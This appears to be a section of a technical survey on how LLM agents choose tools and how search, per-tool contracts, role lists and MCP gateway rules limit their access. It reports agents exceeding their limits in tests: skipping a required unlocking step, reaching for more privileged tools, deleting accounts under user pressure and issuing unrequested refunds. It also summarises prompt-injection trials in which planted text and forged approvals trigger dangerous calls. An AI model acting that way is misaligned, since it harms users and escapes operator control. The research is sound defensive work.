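Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, offer a way to measure this risk. The tester defines what counts as a satisfactory choice and how tools are added to the catalogue. Each trial runs one request through ten rounds, with a new set of added tools in each round, and the agent passes only if every choice is satisfactory. The results of 1,000 trials are used to calculate an upper bound on the agent's true pass rate at 95% confidence. If an agent passed 180 of them, the bound would be about 0.20.

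Four small open-weight models got roughly that in the two hardest tests. In one, the added tools looked suitable but didn't do the job, and in the other, near-duplicates crowded the search results. The same models chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time from the original catalogue, but those figures are for a single choice, and ten correct choices in a row is much harder. A single round gives a fairer measure of the damage, which was still large. The one-round bound for Llama 3.1 8B in the first test fell to 0.50, from 0.81 with no added tools. Search was only part of the problem, because the ten-round bound reached only 0.43 even when Yeon and colleagues ensured that a correct tool was always on the list.

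An upper bound can show that an agent is unreliable under the stated conditions, but not that it is safe. Even with a bound of 0.90, the true rate could be much lower. The result also depends on how the tester adds tools. Here the tester chose each round's additions in light of the model's previous choice, so this is a stress test and a poor forecast of how a catalogue normally grows.

### What the model sees and what it can call

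Retrieval changes which tools the model is shown, but the agent can still call every tool in the catalogue unless someone also changes its permissions. If a search shows the domain agent five of the company's 2,000 tools, the gateway may still run a request for any of the others. The model could find one with another search or use a name it read in a document. Swarms, which makes software for building agents, describes the tools behind its search as "registered and executable" before the model has received their schemas. A code example in Anthropic's guide to tool search uses one wildcard to pre-approve every tool on a server, including those that no search has loaded.

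A checker therefore has to cover the whole catalogue. With three tools, one rule covered every deletion. A catalogue of 2,000 might include another team's tool that deletes a whole zone, and a search could return it at any step. A developer who had reviewed only the usual five results wouldn't know to write a rule for it.

TRACER's banking test shows why hiding a tool doesn't reliably block it. The bank requires agents to call an unlocking tool before they open an account. In one example, GPT-5.4 skipped this step when it saw the full list of tools. TRACER hid `open_bank_account` because no successful run had reached it without unlocking it first. But if the agent departed from the known paths, TRACER would go back to searching descriptions and might show the tool, so the bank would still need software that refuses the call.

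Some systems base visibility on permission. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for tool access, defines the visible tools for an application *a* like this:

VisibleTools(*a*) = { *t* : RequiredScopes(*t*) ⊆ Scopes(*a*) and PolicyAllows(*a*, *t*) }

*Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that lists a tool only if the application holds every permission the tool requires and company policy allows its use, regardless of how well the tool matches the request. The gateway applies the same filter when an agent asks for the list and again when it makes a call, so a model that guesses a hidden tool's name is refused.

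Search can work within these limits. Arcade's search ranks only the tools on a gateway's approved list, and the gateway rechecks that list and the user's consent on every call. Hermes runs its deferred tools through a general wrapper, but its developer, Nous Research, says each local call gets its own permission check, schema validation and approval. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) argues for a narrower limit, under which an agent could call a tool only if the user's request justified the tool's effect. This would require inferring permissions from a sentence, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe as an open problem.

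### Do agents turn to general tools when a search fails?

An agent that can't find the right tool may be able to do the job another way. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, always keeps its built-in tools loaded, including a shell, but it has to search for most tools from MCP servers. Anthropic's kit for building agents also loads a shell at the start. If the domain agent worked this way and its search missed `delete_dns_record`, it could try a shell command, which the checker's rule doesn't cover.

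There seems to be no published evidence on how often this happens. Mak and colleagues gave agents a shell alongside narrow tools, but their measure of recovery counts only cases where the next shell command after a failure starts with the same program, so it can't show an agent switching from one kind of tool to another. Zhang's agents often lacked a tool they needed, but they could call only the operations on their list and a few for the user's account details.

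Two related results make such a switch plausible. In the ToolPrivBench scenarios, many models moved to a more privileged tool after ordinary ones failed. When GPT-5.4 was given the full tool list in Kher and colleagues' retail tasks, it chose the general tool `get_order_details` in 36.4% of the steps where one of five narrower tools was right. Neither result involved a failed search. A direct test would remove a needed tool from the search index, leave a shell available, and count how often the agent searched again, reported that the tool was missing, or used the shell.

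## Can the list be shortened by rule instead of by search?

A developer can decide in advance when each tool should appear, so that the list doesn't depend on how a request is worded. The rule may be a fixed list for each job. It may also depend on what the agent has already done. For example, `delete_dns_record` can stay hidden until the agent has identified a record and the engineer has approved its deletion.

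### Showing a tool only when its conditions hold

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, propose a filter that works from declared conditions. Each tool has a contract, which lists the facts the agent needs before using the tool and the facts the tool produces. For the domain agent, the contracts could look like this:

| Tool | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| `list_dns_records` | Zone, record name | Record identified |
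| `ask_approval` | Record identified | Deletion approved |
| `delete_dns_record` | Record identified, deletion approved | Record deleted |
| `create_dns_record` | Zone, record name, type, address | Record created |

The second tool is new. It shows the engineer the record and waits for a yes or no.

The engineer's request supplies the zone and the name, and the goal is "record deleted". The filter looks for the shortest chain of tools from the known facts to the goal. Here the chain is list, ask, delete, and the filter shows the model only the first tool. When `list_dns_records` returns the A record, the filter adds "record identified" to the known facts, plans again, and shows only `ask_approval`. Once the engineer agrees, it shows `delete_dns_record`. It never shows `create_dns_record`, because the task needs nothing that tool produces.

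A tool that requires facts *R* and produces facts *E* can run when *R* ⊆ *s*, where *s* is the set of known facts. After the call, *s* becomes *s* ∪ *E*, and the task is complete when *s* contains the goal.

The model still fills in the arguments. The filter records only that a fact is known, not its value, so if the model looked up `shop` by mistake, "record identified" would still be true. The engineer would have to notice the wrong name in the approval request.

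### The test on 100 synthetic tools

Babu and Iyer invented 100 tools for their test. Some were for calendars, email and files, and others were distractors, such as `search_email_ids` alongside `search_emails`. Four models attempted 102 tasks, and software returned prepared results instead of running the tools.

| Tools shown | Average number per step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
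|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Best 5 by keywords | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Best 10 by keywords | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| All whose needs are met | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| All on the shortest path | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Next on the shortest path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

The 99% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model sees only one tool, which the planner has already selected. The planner uses contracts and goals that Babu and Iyer wrote for the same tasks that the answer key covers. Each correct tool also returned a prepared result, so wrong arguments seem to have had little effect on the score.

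Models did worse when shown only the tools whose requirements were met than when shown every tool, even though the shorter list always included the right tool and the full list contained all the same distractors. Perhaps the full list helped models plan by showing that `update_event` takes an event ID, which they would have to search for first.

The benefit also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 48% to 94% with the filter. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite already completed every task with all 100 tools available, so for them the filter mainly reduced token use.

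In *ToolMenuBench* (2026), Babu and Iyer repeated the comparison with seven models, most of them newer, and with 25, 100 and 250 synthetic tools. The filter raised success from 32.1% to 85.7%. Showing the full path scored only 24.0%, but this isn't comparable with the 99% in the first test because this version included tools on any valid path and averaged 26 tools per step. With the filter, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed every task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 62.2%. The filter left about one tool in view, so Sonnet must have had some other difficulty, perhaps with the format of the calls.

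The 32.1% is also hard to reconcile with the results of Patel and colleagues, whose 14 models lost about two points when the list grew to 128 unrelated tools. Near-duplicate distractors and the artificial tasks may each explain part of the difference. These scores show that good contracts can guide a weak model, but they are a poor predictor of how much a company would gain on its own catalogue.

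### When the goal or a contract is wrong

Both tests gave the filter the correct goal. In practice, software has to infer the goal from the request, and "sort out old-shop" could mean deleting the record or repairing it. *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) tested seven models with 32 tools on tasks that included 40 vague requests, such as "take care of this email". When the software always acted on its best guess, agents completed 52.9% of the vague tasks and carried out the wrong goal in 46.8% of runs. When agents could see all 32 tools, they completed 71.4% of the vague tasks. A wrong guess hides the tools needed for the real goal, so the model can't correct the mistake.

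Letting the software ask the user when it was unsure raised success on the vague requests to 97.5%, but users with a clear request got an unnecessary question 16.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model, had little to gain because it completed 97.5% of all 120 tasks with every tool in view.

Someone also has to write the contracts, and *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) used language models to do it. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation, the filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of steps, a wrong one at 8.1% and none at 7.8%. The tasks averaged just under three steps, so if these misses were independent, nearly four tasks in ten would include at least one. In one typical error, the model recorded that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed an event ID, so the filter found no connection between them.

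Adding records of past calls removed all of these errors. But the records came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, and a company that has just connected a new server has no such records. Babu and Iyer advise people to review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share.

The contracts must also use one vocabulary. If one team's tool produces `record_id` and another team's needs `dns_record_identifier`, the planner treats them as different facts. MCP gives little help with this. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), a proposal that became part of the July 2026 version, notes that a model has to infer from names and descriptions that one tool's output is another's input. Servers can attach annotations about a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their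 Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports finding no evaluation of whether agents use such annotations. The company that runs the agent would therefore have to write or check most contracts itself.

### Weighing each tool's risk

The shortest path can be the most dangerous. Suppose the catalogue also contains `delete_zone`, which needs only a zone. Deleting the test zone deletes everything in it, including old-shop, so an accurate contract would list "record deleted" among the tool's products. The filter would select this one step over the three-step route and show the model only `delete_zone`.

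Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, add a risk level to each contract and a separate approval for risky tools. If every call costs the same, they score a path like this:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk of the tools on the path

A read-only tool has a risk of 0, a reversible change has 1, and an action that is irreversible or visible outside the company has 4. The developer sets λ, which is 2 by default. The filter chooses the path with the lowest score, then withholds any risky tool until its approval is among the known facts. If no trusted step can supply the approval, the filter shows no risky tool.

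The weights wouldn't protect the test zone. Both deletion tools are irreversible, so each adds 8 points, and the route through `delete_zone` scores 9 against at least 10 for the other. Only the approval requirement protects the zone, and only if approval to delete a record doesn't also count as approval to delete a zone. In Iyer and Babu's registry, `delete_email` and `delete_file` require the same approval, `deletion_approved`, which `read_email` and `read_file` supply. The paper treats such tools as trusted because they work from verified metadata, but a file's metadata doesn't show that anyone wants the file deleted. A safer contract would require a person to approve the deletion of the particular record.

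Iyer and Babu tested their filter against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They used a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was on its list. The attack succeeded in all 240 trials with the full list, in 25% with the original filter and in none with the risk-aware one. Seven language models produced the same rates with the two filters, because 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut and the filter left the models almost nothing else to call. When the planted text could also forge an approval, the risk-aware filter's rate rose to 25%.

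A strict filter can also block legitimate work. With λ at 0.5, Iyer and Babu's filter withheld a necessary tool in half the tasks that required a risky one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring such false denials alongside the attacks a system prevents.

### Lists by role, group or agent

Many companies could start with a fixed list for each role. The domain agent would see only its three tools, not the other 1,997 in the company's catalogue. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a similar arrangement for GitHub's agentic workflows, where the MCP server is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions makes changes, and a gateway list determines which tools an agent can see.

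A server can also split its tools into optional groups, as GitHub's does. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe their company's product, Skilder, which lets the agent open groups as it works. The agent starts with four general tools and a list of roles. When it opens a role, it gets that role's instructions and tools, and it can open a second role during the same task. Skilder blocks calls to tools from any role the agent hasn't opened.

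A developer can instead create several agents with short lists and a coordinator that passes each job to the right agent. Stettler and colleagues compared this arrangement with a simulated version of Skilder and with a single list of all the tools, using six models. The test included only 15 tools in four roles, so it provides better evidence about control than about long lists.

In one scenario, a user pressed a support agent to delete some accounts. The agent deleted them in 23 of 60 trials with the single list, and in 3 with four specialists, one of them an administrator. It never deleted them with Skilder, whose session excluded the administrator role, or with the specialists once the team removed the administrator. Either design could therefore prevent the deletions by removing access.

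A role list doesn't limit what an agent does with the tools it keeps. When a user asked for a $1,200 refund, the support specialist still had a refund tool with no maximum. Skilder also checked the amount, so no refund above $500 went through. However, two weaker models made nine partial refunds of $500 that nobody had requested.

Short lists can make an agent less likely to succeed when a job spans more than one role. When the task was to change a customer's plan and fix a broken feature, GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten trials with the single list, seven with Skilder and one as a team of specialists. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in ten, nine and six, respectively. However, Gemma 4 31B failed every trial with the single list and passed every trial with the other two designs.

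### What MCP lets a server hide

The July 2026 version of MCP limits where a developer can put such a filter. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server's tool list must not vary from one connection to another or change as a side effect of other requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this as a change from the November 2025 version. The domain server therefore can't add `delete_dns_record` to its list in response to the agent calling `list_dns_records`.

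Alexander gives the example of a database server whose `query` tool appeared only after a call to `connect_database`. That pattern is no longer allowed. It prevented hosts from reusing a server's stored tool list. It was also unreliable because session length varied between hosts. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, so a tool revealed by one call could be gone by the next.

A server can still return different lists for different credentials, so lists by role are allowed. Its list can also change over time, for example when the company installs a new version or widens a user's permissions. The host can still choose which definitions it passes to the model, so a filter based on contracts belongs in the host. A gateway has less freedom, because the host treats it like any other server. Skilder's approach should still comply, since its own list always contains the same four tools.

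When tools must be called in a set order, Alexander recommends listing every tool and putting the dependency into the arguments. `query` would always be visible but would need a `connection_id` that only `connect_database` returns, and `delete_dns_record` could require an ID from `list_dns_records`. The server could also pause the deletion and return a request for confirmation. The host would show this request to the engineer, then repeat the call with the answer. This approach saves no tokens, but it prevents premature deletions. According to the specification, holding an ID doesn't prove permission, so the server must still check the caller's rights on every call.

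### Choosing between rules and search

| | Search | Declared conditions | Lists by role or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people maintain | Descriptions and an index | A contract for every tool and a way to identify goals | A list for each role |
| An unforeseen task | Can find any tool with a suitable description | Fails if no contract leads to the goal | Fails outside the role unless the agent can add another |
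| Is a hidden tool also forbidden? | Only with a separate check | Only with a separate check | Yes, if the server applies the same permissions to calls |

The evidence doesn't settle whether filtering by rule is more accurate than search, because Babu and Iyer compared their filter with simple keyword matching and left embedding search for later work. Their filter probably does best on routine jobs with a known order of steps, where a search can miss a tool that the request never mentions. When the planner finds no path for an unusual request, they suggest falling back on search or asking the user.

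Iyer and Babu's protection against injected calls assumes that other software refuses every tool outside the visible list. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) implements that refusal in the operating system. The agent runs in an isolated compartment, with connections only to the functions its task needs. In the paper's tests, each task's list of functions came from the benchmark's reference solution. A company would have to draw up such a list before it knew exactly how the agent would do the job.

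Writing contracts for all 2,000 tools would take a lot of work, but a company could write them for just the few that delete, send or pay, and use search within each role for the rest. A merged tool would need a condition for each of its actions. The company might not even have to hide the risky tools. In another of Stettler and colleagues' scenarios, agents were supposed to offer a customer two alternatives before issuing a refund. With all the tools in view and no enforcement, they issued refunds too early in 9 of 30 trials. When a gateway blocked early refunds, that number fell to zero, and agents completed 27 of the 30 tasks, up from 20.
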